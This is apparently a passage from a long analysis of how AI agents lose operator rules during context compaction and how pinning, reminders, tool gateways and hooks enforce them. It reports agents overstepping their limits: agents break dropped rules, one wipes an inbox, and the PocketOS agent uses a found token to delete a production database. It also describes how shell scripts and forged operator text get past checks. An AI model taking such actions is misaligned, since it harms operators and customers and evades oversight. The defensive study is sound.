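The space allowed for the summary also matters. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The email rule as written earlier is eight words long, so it would take up more than half of a 15-word summary. Chen kept summaries tight in the main experiment, citing production guidance that recommends aggressive compaction. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a harness that allows summaries of a page or two.

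A longer summary has limited benefit on a long task, because the harness may compact the history several times, and any of the summaries could omit the rule. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% before the first round to 78% after the fourth.

### Company rules and rules the model would follow anyway

Compaction did far more damage to some rules than to others:

| Rule | Rise in violations after compaction |
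|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Send email only inside the company | 62 points |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 points |
| Spend no more than $100 on a purchase | 43 points |
| Run database commands only in one approved region | 33 points |
| Do not delete production data | 14 points |
| Do not read a private login key | 10 points |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |
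| Do not turn off audit logging | 0 points |

The average rise was 50 points for the five company rules at the top and 6 points for the four safety rules at the bottom. Models often follow the safety rules without being told, so losing the instruction makes little difference. But they don't learn from training that this particular company keeps its contracts away from outside lawyers.

A company could easily miss this if it tests its agent after compaction with only the most alarming requests, because the agent may refuse them all even when the summary has dropped every company rule. A better test uses a request that the company's rules forbid but another firm would accept.

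### Where the rule was and how the harness made room

Chen gave three models the same company rules in different ways, then compacted the history. Violations did not rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. This is unsurprising, since the rule never left the context, but it confirms that the models kept following a preserved rule after the history around it was compacted. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came in a user's message, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was a tool's output.

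Yue had given her instruction in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that text in OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` file survives compaction. Afterwards, the agent told her that it had added her rule there. Yet the memory entries in Chen's experiment did badly, because they were part of the history that the harness compacted. So a rule is not necessarily safe because a product stores it in "memory". It is safe if the harness reloads the file after each compaction, as Anthropic's does with `CLAUDE.md`.

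The violation rate also depended on the compaction method. It reached 38% when the harness dropped the oldest messages, 36% with hierarchical compaction and 26% when a model wrote an ordinary summary. It stayed at 0% when the harness kept the oldest turn along with the most recent ones.

That last method worked because the rule was in the oldest turn. According to Tom's Hardware, Yue asked the agent to check "this inbox too" when it was already archiving email from other accounts. A harness that kept only the start and end of her conversation could still have dropped her instruction from the middle.

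These failures also occurred outside Chen's own harness. In 20 runs with DeepSeek on each of three published tools for managing an agent's history, the violation rate rose to 65% with a summarising memory in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's summariser and 100% with a buffer from AutoGen. The AutoGen buffer keeps only recent messages, so it always dropped the rule. GLM had kept the rule in its own summaries, but its violation rate reached 70% with LangMem.

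### Keeping the rule out of the summary

Chen's remedy is pinning, which the harness carries out in four steps. It stores the exact wording of each rule separately from the history. When the context fills up, it summarises everything else. It then inserts the stored rules, word for word, next to the new summary. Finally, it checks that the resulting context still contains them. For the email rule, the code might look like this:

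```python
pinned = ["Never send email to an address outside example.com."]

def compact(history):
    summary = summarise(history)          # may leave out the rule
    context = [system_prompt] + pinned + [summary]
    if not all_present(pinned, context):
        stop("A pinned rule is missing")
    return context
```

With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after ordinary compaction. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, under 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, and the harness inserted it once per compaction. Pinning still worked when Chen added 15 unrelated rules.

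An agent could get the same perfect score by refusing everything, so Chen also tested permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or making a purchase below the spending limit. The agents completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with it in the full history. Chen suggests that a rule is easier to apply precisely when it stands on its own. The gap is only about seven runs out of 84, but the results show no sign that pinning made the agents overcautious.

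A rule in a preserved system message worked as well as a pinned one. An operator who controls the system prompt can therefore put the email rule there and may not need to pin it separately. Pinning is more useful for rules that arrive later, from a user, a stored memory or a policy document the agent opens.

Those rules are also the hardest to identify. Chen's method works only for a rule that the harness can extract as a quotable sentence. A company can list its own rules in advance, but the harness would have had to recognise Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" as a lasting restriction rather than part of her latest request. A user can help by asking the agent to save such an instruction in a file that the harness reloads, if the user knows which file that is.

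Pinning is still in-band control, and in some runs it is defeated by text that falsely claims the operator's authority. The model receives both genuine and forged operator updates as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Chen therefore concludes that the operator's authority needs a channel outside the context.

### When a rule survives in the wrong form

A summary can also keep a rule in a damaged form. In *Ghost in the Context*, Igor Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three failures, each of which could affect the email rule. In "eviction", the rule disappears. In "aliasing", a weaker version replaces it, such as "be careful with outside recipients", which would allow the agent to send the contract as long as it took care. In "binding instability", the wording remains but applies to the wrong thing. If the rule was "do not send it outside the company" and the summary is now about another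 document, "it" no longer refers to the contract.

Pinning a rule's exact words prevents the weaker version from replacing the original. It does not clarify what a word like "it" refers to, so anyone writing a rule that may need pinning should name the document, the people and the action in full.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, tested SafeContext, a system similar to Chen's pinning, with much less encouraging results. SafeContext reserved part of the context for rules and could repeat them close to the final request when space ran short. The share of answers that followed every rule rose from about 2.7% when old text was simply cut off to 6.1% with SafeContext and reminders. This was no better overall than using a good structured summary.

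The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because pinning does little for a model that doesn't follow the rules in its context. Chen's models followed the rule every time it was in context, so putting it back was enough. Santos-Grueiro used three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave them only 260 tokens for the rules, the history and the request together. Those models usually broke at least one rule even with SafeContext in place.

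A later version of the paper leaves out SafeContext and uses recorded tasks from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, to test which rules would survive their compaction methods. Rules in a protected system position always survived, but rules in the ordinary history did not always do so. Two OpenHands methods kept them while there was room, then lost or weakened them every time once space became tight enough. One AutoGen method, apparently the one that keeps both ends of the history, preserved 43% of them when space was least tight and none when it was tightest. These results agree with Chen's for different channels and are another reason not to rely on keeping the first turn.

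### When losing the rule did no harm

The later version also reports an important contrary result from 90 runs with larger models. The models never proposed a forbidden action, although compaction removed or damaged the rule 20 times and a tool that could break it was always available. They completed 60 of the tasks safely, refused nine unnecessarily and gave badly formed answers in the other 21.

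Twenty runs is a small sample, but if the agents had broken the missing rules at the 38% rate in Chen's study, the chance of seeing no violations would be less than one in 10,000. The tasks must therefore have differed in a way that affected the results. Chen chose requests that an agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. Santos-Grueiro notes that the tool descriptions contained hints about the policy in all 90 runs, so the models could have inferred what to avoid even after the rule was gone.

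Compacting the history normally leaves tool definitions unchanged, so an operator might be able to preserve part of a rule by writing it into the description of the tool it governs. For example, the description of an email tool could read "Send an email to a colleague at example.com". Neither study tested this directly.

Pinning can also fail when there are more rules than fit in the space set aside for them, as may happen at a large company. Santos-Grueiro simulated 48 cases with limited space. In 25 of them, pinning without a size check called the model with some of the active rules missing. When the harness first checked that the complete set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of calling the model. The paper also proposes ControlCapsule, a design that records where each rule came from and checks the agent's proposed actions, but it reports no measured advantage over replaying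 the exact rules with the size check.

If the harness stops, the employee has to wait while somebody shortens the rules, splits the task or finds more room. But the harness can at least report that the rules did not fit. If it carries on with an incomplete set, nobody may notice the problem until a contract has gone to an outside lawyer.

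## What does repetition cost as the context grows?

Pinning inserts about 47 tokens once per compaction, which is negligible. Regular reminders can use many more tokens, because the harness resends the whole history at every turn. If the harness keeps a reminder from turn 10, the model will have processed it 191 times by turn 200.

### Tokens read over a whole run

Suppose each turn adds g tokens to the context. The model reads g tokens at the first turn, 2g at the second and so on. Over N turns it reads

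```
g + 2g + ... + Ng  =  g·N(N + 1)/2  ≈  gN²/2
```

Now suppose the harness adds a reminder of r tokens every k turns, which makes N/k reminders. If the reminders stay in the history, the model reads each one for about half the run on average, but only once if the harness removes it after one call.

```
kept:      (N/k) · r · (N/2)  =  rN²/(2k)
removed:   (N/k) · r · 1      =  rN/k
```

The cost of reminders kept in the context grows with the square of the run's length, N, as does the cost of everything else. The ratio of the first cost to the second is r/(kg), so the relative overhead doesn't depend on N.

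Take a run of 200 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, with a 500-token reminder, or about a page of rules. Without reminders the model reads 20.1 million tokens. The exact sums for the reminders are:

| Reminder | Extra tokens read | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 turns, kept | 960,000 | 4.8% |
| Every turn, kept | 10,050,000 | 50% |
| Every 10 turns, removed | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Every turn, removed | 100,000 | 0.5% |

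Real agents vary widely in how much text they add to the context each turn. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed 4,265 coding sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code and Codex. When the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per turn. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports about 350 tokens per turn for benchmark tasks. Adding a 500-token reminder every ten turns, and keeping each one in the context, would therefore increase the text the model reads by about 3% in the developers' sessions and 14% in the benchmark runs.

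Repeating only the email rule adds far fewer tokens. A one-line reminder of about 15 tokens adds only 1.5% to the example's token count, even if the harness keeps a copy from every turn. The added tokens become a serious objection mainly when an operator repeats a whole policy.

These formulas also assume that reminders don't change the number of turns. Because the number of tokens read grows with N², a reminder that made the run 10% longer by causing unnecessary turns would add about 21% to the tokens read, several times what a 500-token reminder every ten turns adds. A reminder that prevented unnecessary turns could save at least as many tokens as it added.

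### What caching changes

Most of those 20.1 million tokens are text that the model has already processed, and prompt caching makes rereading it cheap. Let w be the price of new text and c the price of cached text, both relative to the normal input price. The input bill, measured in normal-price tokens, is then

```
bill = w·gN + c·gN(N − 1)/2
```

With w = 1 and c = 0.1, the example costs 200,000 + 1,990,000 = 2.19 million, 89% less than without a cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of a company using Claude Code, estimates a similar saving in practice, with caching cutting the company's Claude bill by 88.6%.

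Reminders at the end of the context work well with this system. Twenty of them add 10,000 new tokens and 950,000 cached ones, which together cost as much as 105,000 tokens at the normal price, so the overhead is still about 5%.

Changing the start of the context is far more expensive, because everything after the change can no longer be read from the cache. A harness that does this every ten turns loses the cache discount on 9,000 tokens at turn 10, 19,000 at turn 20 and so on, up to 199,000 at turn 200. That comes to 2.08 million tokens, each costing 0.9 units more than it would have from the cache. The extra 1.87 million units add 85% to the original bill, although only 20 of the 200 calls have changed.

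Current prices make the penalty worse, because providers charge extra for storing new text in the cache and some have cut the price of reading it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached text at a tenth of the input price for most models, a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. New text costs 1.25 times the input price if the cache is to hold it for five minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same 1.25 for new text and a tenth for cached text. For the 200-turn run, input alone would cost:

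| Model | No reminders | Append every 10 turns | Change the start every 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $22.40 | + $1.08 (5%) | + $23.92 (107%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.98 | + $0.24 (5%) | + $9.98 (200%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.98 | + $0.29 (5%) | + $20.38 (341%) |

The percentage for changing the start rises as cached text gets cheaper, because the operator has a bigger discount to lose.

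Operators can also break the cache by accident. A timestamp in the system prompt changes the start of the context at every call. Editing a tool's description invalidates the entire cache, because tool definitions come before the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. To add an instruction with system authority partway through a run, an operator using Claude Opus 4.8 can append a system message to the conversation, which leaves the cache intact.

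### Measurements from agent runs

In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of the models' input came from the cache. Even at the discounted price, rereading this input made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, while the models' output made up only 11.2%. Reminders kept in the context add to the cost of rereading.

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran more than 500 research sessions with a 10,000-token system prompt. In one condition, they put a fresh random identifier at the start of every call. Keeping the start stable instead cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. The changing identifier also delayed the first token of each reply.

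The formula predicts a multiple of about nine for the 200-turn example. The gap is partly because the sessions in this study were shorter and most of the saving came from the large system prompt. Lumer and colleagues also recorded separately the cost of first filling the cache, so caching looks slightly better than it would on an operator's bill.

*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents whose harness kept the ten most recent tool results and replaced older ones with a placeholder. From the eleventh command onwards, this changed the history at every turn. Without a cache discount, it cut costs by 19% and 25% for the two models in the main test. When cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, it cost 116% and 87% more than leaving the history alone.

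The researchers recalculated the bills with the agents' actions held fixed to find out why. For the first model, the broken cache accounted for 90 of the 116 percentage points. The rest came from changes in the agent's behaviour, such as rereading files after the harness had hidden them. The researchers ran open models on their own servers and calculated costs by multiplying token counts by assumed prices. But the direction of the effect agrees with the formula, and its size is a good reason to avoid small edits to old text.

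### Removing reminders without breaking the cache

Removing a reminder also edits the history, but it adds little processing if the harness does it at the next call. Everything before the reminder still matches the cache, and the text after it is new and has to be processed anyway.

If every request ends in a temporary reminder, Anthropic's automatic cache setting never produces a match, even when the reminder's wording stays the same. The cache stores an entry only at a marked point, and the automatic setting marks the last block of the request. When that block is a reminder that the next request omits, the next request cannot match the entry. By the published rules, the 200-turn run on Claude Opus 5.5 would then cost about $101 instead of $4.98. Placing the mark just before the reminder would reduce the cost to about $5.38.

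Leaving a reminder in place for a while and removing it later is usually a poor bargain. Yang and colleagues give a rule for when removing text saves money. Let B be the number of tokens removed, S the number of tokens after them and R the number of calls still to come. If new text costs the normal input price, removal pays when

```
R · c · B  >  (1 − c) · S
```

The left side is what the operator saves on later calls, and the right side is the extra cost of processing the following text again. If a 500-token reminder has 10,000 tokens after it and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, removing the reminder saves money only if more than 180 calls remain.

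Deleting old reminders may therefore cost an operator more than keeping them. If the harness adds a reminder every ten turns and deletes the previous one each time, the overhead is about 8%, compared with 5% if it leaves all the old copies in place. There may still be a good reason to delete a reminder that has become false, but deleting it won't save money.

Once the cache has expired, the harness can delete old reminders or correct the system prompt at no extra charge, because the provider has to process the whole context again anyway. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, and each use renews them, so an entry has usually expired by the time an employee returns from lunch. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the data of Zhu and colleagues that, on average, 96% of a call's input was cached after a pause of under a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an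 hour. Compaction is a similar opportunity to make these changes, because it replaces the history anyway.

### The cost in room

Cached tokens are cheap, but they take up as much of the context window as any others. At 1,000 tokens per turn, a 200,000-token window fills in 200 turns. If each turn also adds a 500-token reminder that stays in the context, the window fills in 133 turns, and a third of it is repeated rules. With a reminder every ten turns, the window lasts for 190 turns.

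The cost formulas change once the harness starts compacting the history, because the context can no longer grow without limit. If each compaction reduces the context to almost nothing, its length varies between about zero and 200,000 tokens, and the model reads about 100,000 tokens per call on average, with or without reminders. Over a very long run, reminders kept in the history therefore add little to the number of tokens read per call, but they make compaction more frequent. In the example, the harness would compact the history three times in 400 turns instead of twice.

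Repeating one rule too often could cause the agent to lose another, because each extra compaction could leave a rule that a user gave in the chat out of the summary.

Larger windows postpone the problem, but some providers charge higher rates for long requests. GPT-6 Astra can hold 1,050,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubles the price of all input in any request above 272,000. Without reminders, the 200-turn run stays below that threshold. If the context keeps a reminder from every turn, the run crosses it at turn 182, and the overhead rises from 50% to about 76%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges five times as much for requests above 100,000 tokens. The same reminders would trigger that increase at turn 67 instead of turn 101.

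### How often is often enough?

The arithmetic gives the overhead of any repetition schedule, but choosing one depends on why a rule weakens, if it does. Gamage offers two explanations without separating them. In one passage, Gamage writes that repeating a rule "resets attentional distance", which suggests that the rule weakens as its last copy gets further back. In another, the rule competes with all the accumulated text for attention, which suggests that it weakens as its share of the context shrinks.

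If distance matters, one recent copy is enough at any length. The operator chooses the largest acceptable gap, D tokens, and repeats the rule every D/g turns. Gamage's rough budget of 15,000 tokens would mean repeating it every 15 turns in the example. That budget is based on a 50% failure rate, so a careful operator would choose a shorter gap. Old copies don't help, and the harness can remove each one after use.

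If a rule's effect depends on its share of the context, a single fresh copy has less effect as the run continues. Under the attention formula from the discussion of dilution, the rule keeps a constant share only if its text grows in proportion to everything else. For example, keeping a 500-token policy at 5% of the context takes about 1,050 tokens, or two copies, at turn 20 and about 10,500 tokens, or 21 copies, at turn 200.

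The two explanations therefore lead to opposite advice about old reminders. If the rule's share matters, the harness should keep them, because that is the cheapest way to maintain the share. Adding a new copy roughly every ten turns holds it near 5%, with an overhead of about 5%. Inserting a fresh block of the necessary size at every call and then removing it would add about 48% to the bill when cached tokens are charged at a tenth of the full price, because the provider would charge the full price for the block each time.

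Gamage's main results cannot show whether failures came from the distance to the rules or from the total length of the context. The models read the rules once, near the beginning, so the two grew together. The number of tokens predicted failure better than the number of turns, but that fits both explanations.

For Claude models, tool definitions come at the start of the context, so the 20 extra definitions that Gamage added in that experiment made the context longer without coming between the rules and the reply. They should have increased rule-breaking if the rules' share of the context matters, but not if only their distance from the reply does. Averaged over the six depths, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 51% of trials with the extra definitions and 47% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 24% and 21%. Differences this small could easily be chance, which slightly favours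 distance, but there were too few trials to rule out a modest effect of share.

The experiment by Shen and colleagues suggests the same. The single repeated sentence that prevented most of the added violations barely changed the rule's share of a context of about 6,000 tokens, but it put the rule right next to the decision. It also made clear that the condition still applied, which may be why it helped.

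Researchers could run a simple, direct test by taking a recorded session, placing one copy of the email rule immediately before the employee's request, and varying the earlier history from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens. If the agent complies equally often at both lengths, one recent copy is enough. If it complies less often with the longer history, they can add copies and see whether compliance recovers.

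Until somebody does this, one short reminder just before a risky action seems the best choice for most operators, because it's cheap and the little evidence available slightly favours it. Repeating a full policy every turn and keeping all the copies costs 50% more, and nobody has shown that it protects better.

### What a hook costs

A hook avoids this uncertainty, because checking M emails at h each costs hM at any context length. The email check adds text only after a denial, when it leaves a short message that stays in the history like a kept reminder.

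Hooks also take time. There seem to be no published timings for hooks alone, but Zhu and colleagues measured how long Codex spent on each tool call outside the tool's own running time, which includes starting a shell, scheduling and other overhead. The median was 0.13 seconds, but for one call in a hundred it was 10 seconds or more, perhaps because a person had to approve the call. Even if a hook took the full 0.13 seconds, it would add little to the median of about 5 seconds that the models spent generating at each turn.

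A hook that sends the whole transcript to a second model costs more as the context grows. Suppose the agent sends an email at turns 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200, and the second model reads everything so far each time. It would read 600,000 tokens over the five checks. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* points out that a cache belongs to one model, so if the second model is different from the agent's, it can't use the agent's cache. If it also has the same input price and no cache of its own, the five checks add 27% to the input bill, more than five times as much as repeating a page of rules every ten turns.

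## What do checks on actions stop, and what do they miss?

A hook on the email tool adds little overhead and gives the same verdict at any context length, but neither property shows how many violations it would prevent. Millstone and colleagues measured how many violations their gateway between an agent and its tools prevents, an approach they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement.

They built imitations of Jira, which teams use to track issues, and ServiceNow, which handles requests such as IT support, and filled them with invented records. They assembled 71 tasks for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents had no rules about data, some had six rules in their prompt, and some had the same six rules and the gateway. They tested a few other set-ups only on Sonnet. They ran each task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for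 a total of 3,621 trials.

In the paper's main example, an agent must summarise the issues in one project, but its credential (the password or token that identifies it to the system) can read many projects. The gateway can narrow the request to the right project, remove restricted fields from the reply and mask anything that looks like a password. According to the task specifications, it should let the call through unchanged in 5 tasks, alter the request or the reply in 54, hold the call for approval in 2 and refuse it in 10.

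### What the gateway prevented

A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect in the system behind the tool. A program checked the logs for all three, and language models judged whether the agent had done the work.

| Outcome | No rules | Six written rules | Written rules and gateway |
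|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Adding the gateway to the written rules lowered the failure rate by 57.4 points on a simple average, but Millstone and colleagues base their conclusions on a smaller estimate of 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The tasks came from 35 scenarios, of which 23 had a single task and the largest had 12, so a simple average gives the largest scenario twelve times the weight of most others. The smaller estimate compares matching trials and counts every scenario equally, which is fairer because versions of the same situation are not independent tests.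 Of the 34 scenarios with usable results, adding the gateway lowered the failure rate in 23 and made no difference in 11.

Most of the failures came from what the agents read. For a rule about actions, such as the email rule, the relevant row is the one on forbidden changes, where the rate fell from 5.5% to zero. That is a large improvement, but the headline figure does not mean that a check on outgoing email would prevent violations in half of all runs.

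Failures remained rare with the gateway even when the attacker was persistent. In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could reword its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs with written rules alone, and in 0.9% when the gateway was added. However, the attacker knew nothing about the gateway's policy and did not look for gaps in its software, which a skilled human might do.

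The gateway also seemed to work without the written rules. With Sonnet, it reduced the failure rate from 59.5% to 1.0% when the prompt contained none of the six rules and from 61.9% to 0.0% when the prompt contained all of them.

### Why the prompt changed the answers more than the actions

The six written rules reduced the share of answers that repeated an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But the agents still read protected data almost as often as before, and they made about two-thirds as many forbidden changes.

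An agent usually can't detect a password in an issue until it has read the issue. By then the password is in its context, and a written rule can at most stop the agent from repeating it. The gateway removes the password before the text reaches the model.

This means the main outcome somewhat understates how well prompts work. If a tool returns whole records, even an agent that follows its prompt perfectly fails the test when it opens one that contains a secret. The exposure still matters, because a secret in the context can end up in a later message, by accident or because an attacker's text led the agent to include it. But an operator who cares only about what leaves the company should give more weight to the rows on answers and forbidden changes.

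### Refusing calls was only part of it

Millstone and colleagues also switched on the gateway's functions one group at a time, using Sonnet with the written rules:

| Set-up | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| Written rules only | 38.1% |
| Add control over which calls run and which records come back | 46.7% |
| Add removal of protected fields | 69.4% |
| Add masking of whole values and limits on which fields the agent can change | 88.6% |
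| Add masking of passwords and similar text inside longer passages | 100.0% |

Controlling which calls the agent could make and which records it could read prevented relatively few failures, because these controls could not hide a secret field inside a record the agent was allowed to read. A hook that only allows or refuses a call before it runs provides even less control, because it has no access to the reply.

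That is enough for the email rule, but a rule such as "do not read customers' phone numbers" needs a check on what comes back. Even then, the perfect score in the last row applies only to these tasks. Masking searches for text with a known form, so it could miss an unusual password.

### The price in unfinished work

The agents completed 79.1% of requested tasks with the written rules alone and 60.9% with the gateway added, according to the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The second judge, GPT-5, gave lower figures but a similar fall, from 72.5% to 56.1%.

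Part of this loss was intended. The judge counted a refused task as unfinished even when the policy required the refusal, so none of the 12 tasks that the gateway was meant to refuse or hold could count in its favour. On the remaining 59, agents with the gateway completed about 73%. The paper does not give a matching figure for agents with written rules alone, but the totals imply that it was between about 75%, if they completed all 12 forbidden or held tasks, and 95%, if they completed none. The gateway therefore lowered the completion rate on permitted tasks by somewhere between 2 and 22 percentage points, a range too wide to establish whether the loss was small or large.

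The share of trials completed safely and usefully rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. A trial counted only if the agent avoided all three kinds of failure, used tools as expected, and, in the judge's view, did the permitted work without revealing a protected fact. With scenarios weighted equally, the gain was 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). Much of this gain follows from the definition, because an agent that had read a protected field could not count as safe, however well it did the job.

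Only five tasks needed no intervention, and the agents completed 90% of those with the gateway in place. Ordinary work probably has the opposite mix, with many harmless calls and a few forbidden ones. Five tasks are far too few to estimate how often the gateway would interfere with that work.

### Why a reviewer of final answers came too late

Millstone and colleagues tested whether a second model could give the same protection by reading everything the agent wrote. The second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could pass or replace each message. The agent was Sonnet with the six written rules.

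With Haiku as the reviewer, the failure rate was 58.6%, barely lower than the 61.9% without a reviewer. Haiku saw the agent's messages only after the tools had returned data and made changes. It could withhold an answer that contained a password, but the password was already in the agent's context. It also couldn't reverse a change to a record. In the email example, Haiku would read "I have sent the contract to the lawyer" and could only stop the employee from seeing that message.

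The reviewer also replaced some useful answers. The agent completed 58.7% of tasks with the reviewer and 66.2% with the gateway, and the reviews took 930 extra model calls. These results are evidence against reviewing the final answer, but the trial did not test a second model that judges each proposed action before it runs.

### How far the result carries

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, a data company with its own production version of the gateway, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They published their test materials, and their detailed account of what went wrong is reassuring. For example, in 116 of the main trials, a faulty simulated system mishandled queries that the gateway had narrowed. Excluding those trials changes the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

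The imitation systems are a bigger limitation, since they lack much of the complexity of live ones. The trial also did not test approval by a person, because the test version could hold a call but never release it. Agents could still infer some protected facts from data they were allowed to read, which explains the two remaining failures in the main comparison.

The most important limitation for an operator is that the agents had no way to bypass the gateway. Millstone and colleagues explicitly exclude bypass routes from their claims, but a coding agent with a shell, internet access and a disk full of old files has many of them.

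### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live production database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and PocketOS's customers lost access to their bookings for more than a day.

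The agent had no suitable credential for this, so it looked for one. The founder, Jer Crane, explains in a post quoted in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* that it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and had not realised it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token in a shell command that sent a deletion request directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control an account. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

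PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old copy because its more recent backups appeared to have been deleted along with the volume. Railway later recovered the data.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the rule the agent quoted after deleting the volume prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent did not use it for the deletion. The rule was therefore narrower than Crane and several news outlets suggest when they present this as a case of an agent ignoring its written rules. A model that understood the rule's purpose should still have stopped, as the agent acknowledged in its own explanation. Crane adds that the project also had explicit safety rules, but does not quote them.

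A broader rule might have worked if somebody had anticipated deletion through a cloud provider and the model had followed the rule. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the systems that carry out the action.

### Would a hook have stopped it?

A hook on a dedicated Railway tool would not have run, because the agent sent its request from the shell. The `before_send_email` check would also not run if the agent sent an email from the shell.

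A hook on the shell could have caught this particular request, since the command contained the name of the operation:

```python
def before_shell(command):
    if "volumeDelete" in command:
        return deny("A person must delete volumes")
    return allow()
```

But the agent could have written the request into a script and then run the script, and the hook would have received only a file name. A stricter hook could allow only approved commands, but coding agents need to run the programs they write, and any of those programs can send a request.

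Blocking the agent's machine from connecting to Railway would have stopped requests from both the shell and the scripts. That is practical for an agent that only edits code, but an agent that also deploys the code to Railway needs the connection.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop shell commands or tool calls that might destroy a production environment. He does not say whether PocketOS had them switched on, or why they did not stop this command.

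### Credentials as a control

A credential limits what an agent can do before any policy applies. Let C be everything the agent's credential permits and P everything the gateway's policy permits. Then:

```
through the gateway:        the agent can do what is in both C and P
with the credential itself: the agent can do anything in C
```

The policy no longer restricts the agent once the agent has the credential. Millstone and colleagues' gateway keeps its credential away from the agent for this reason, but that would not have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent found a token left over from another job. A company can protect its gateway's credential and still have an older, more powerful token in a text file.

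The best protection against such a token is to store it where the agent can't read it, and the next best is to tightly limit what it can do. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice of scope obvious.

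Crane complains that Railway's tokens had no useful limits at all. Abdelwahab's list contradicts that, but Crane may be right about this case. A token limited to the staging environment should not have worked on the production database. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the token would have had to cover production. The token types that Abdelwahab lists for scripts differ in how much of the account they reach but not in which operations they allow, so a production token could still have deleted the production volume. Crane wants customers to be able to limit tokens by operation, so that a token for domains can't delete anything.

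Email has the same problem. Permission to send mail usually covers any recipient, so a narrower credential could stop an agent from sending mail but probably could not limit it to recipients inside the company. Such a credential works very well for an agent that only needs to read the inbox or write drafts. If the agent has to send mail, the recipient's address needs a separate check.

### A check at the provider

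Railway was in the best position to stop the deletion, because every request had to reach its servers, whether it came from a tool, a shell command or a script. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway already kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately.

Another Railway customer had discovered the difference before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. An employee replies that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. The safeguard covered the route people normally used, but not the one programs used.

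After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to deletions through the API (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. A delay doesn't prevent the deletion, but it would have made recovery much easier, since Crane says he contacted Railway within ten minutes.

A request for confirmation might not have helped as much, because if the API had asked for the name of the volume, the agent could have supplied it. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person, which works as long as the agent can't read the messages.

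Some of Railway's other protections still cover only one route. According to Railway's documentation, its command-line program refuses to delete files from a volume when an AI agent runs the command. An agent that calls the API directly bypasses this check. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on disk, and claims that with it "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". But the fixed set limits only what an agent does through that server, so it would not have stopped one that had found a full-access token elsewhere.

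For the email rule, the company's mail server is the equivalent of Railway's API. If the server rejects outside recipients for the agent's account, it does so whether the message came from `send_email`, a shell command or a script. The company still has to limit which other credentials and websites the agent can reach.

A delay is less useful for email than for deletions, because a misdirected email is harder to notice in time. PocketOS noticed its deletion quickly because its customers' bookings disappeared. If a mail server held messages to outside addresses for ten minutes, somebody could cancel a contract addressed to the wrong law firm, but no disruption would alert them to the mistake.

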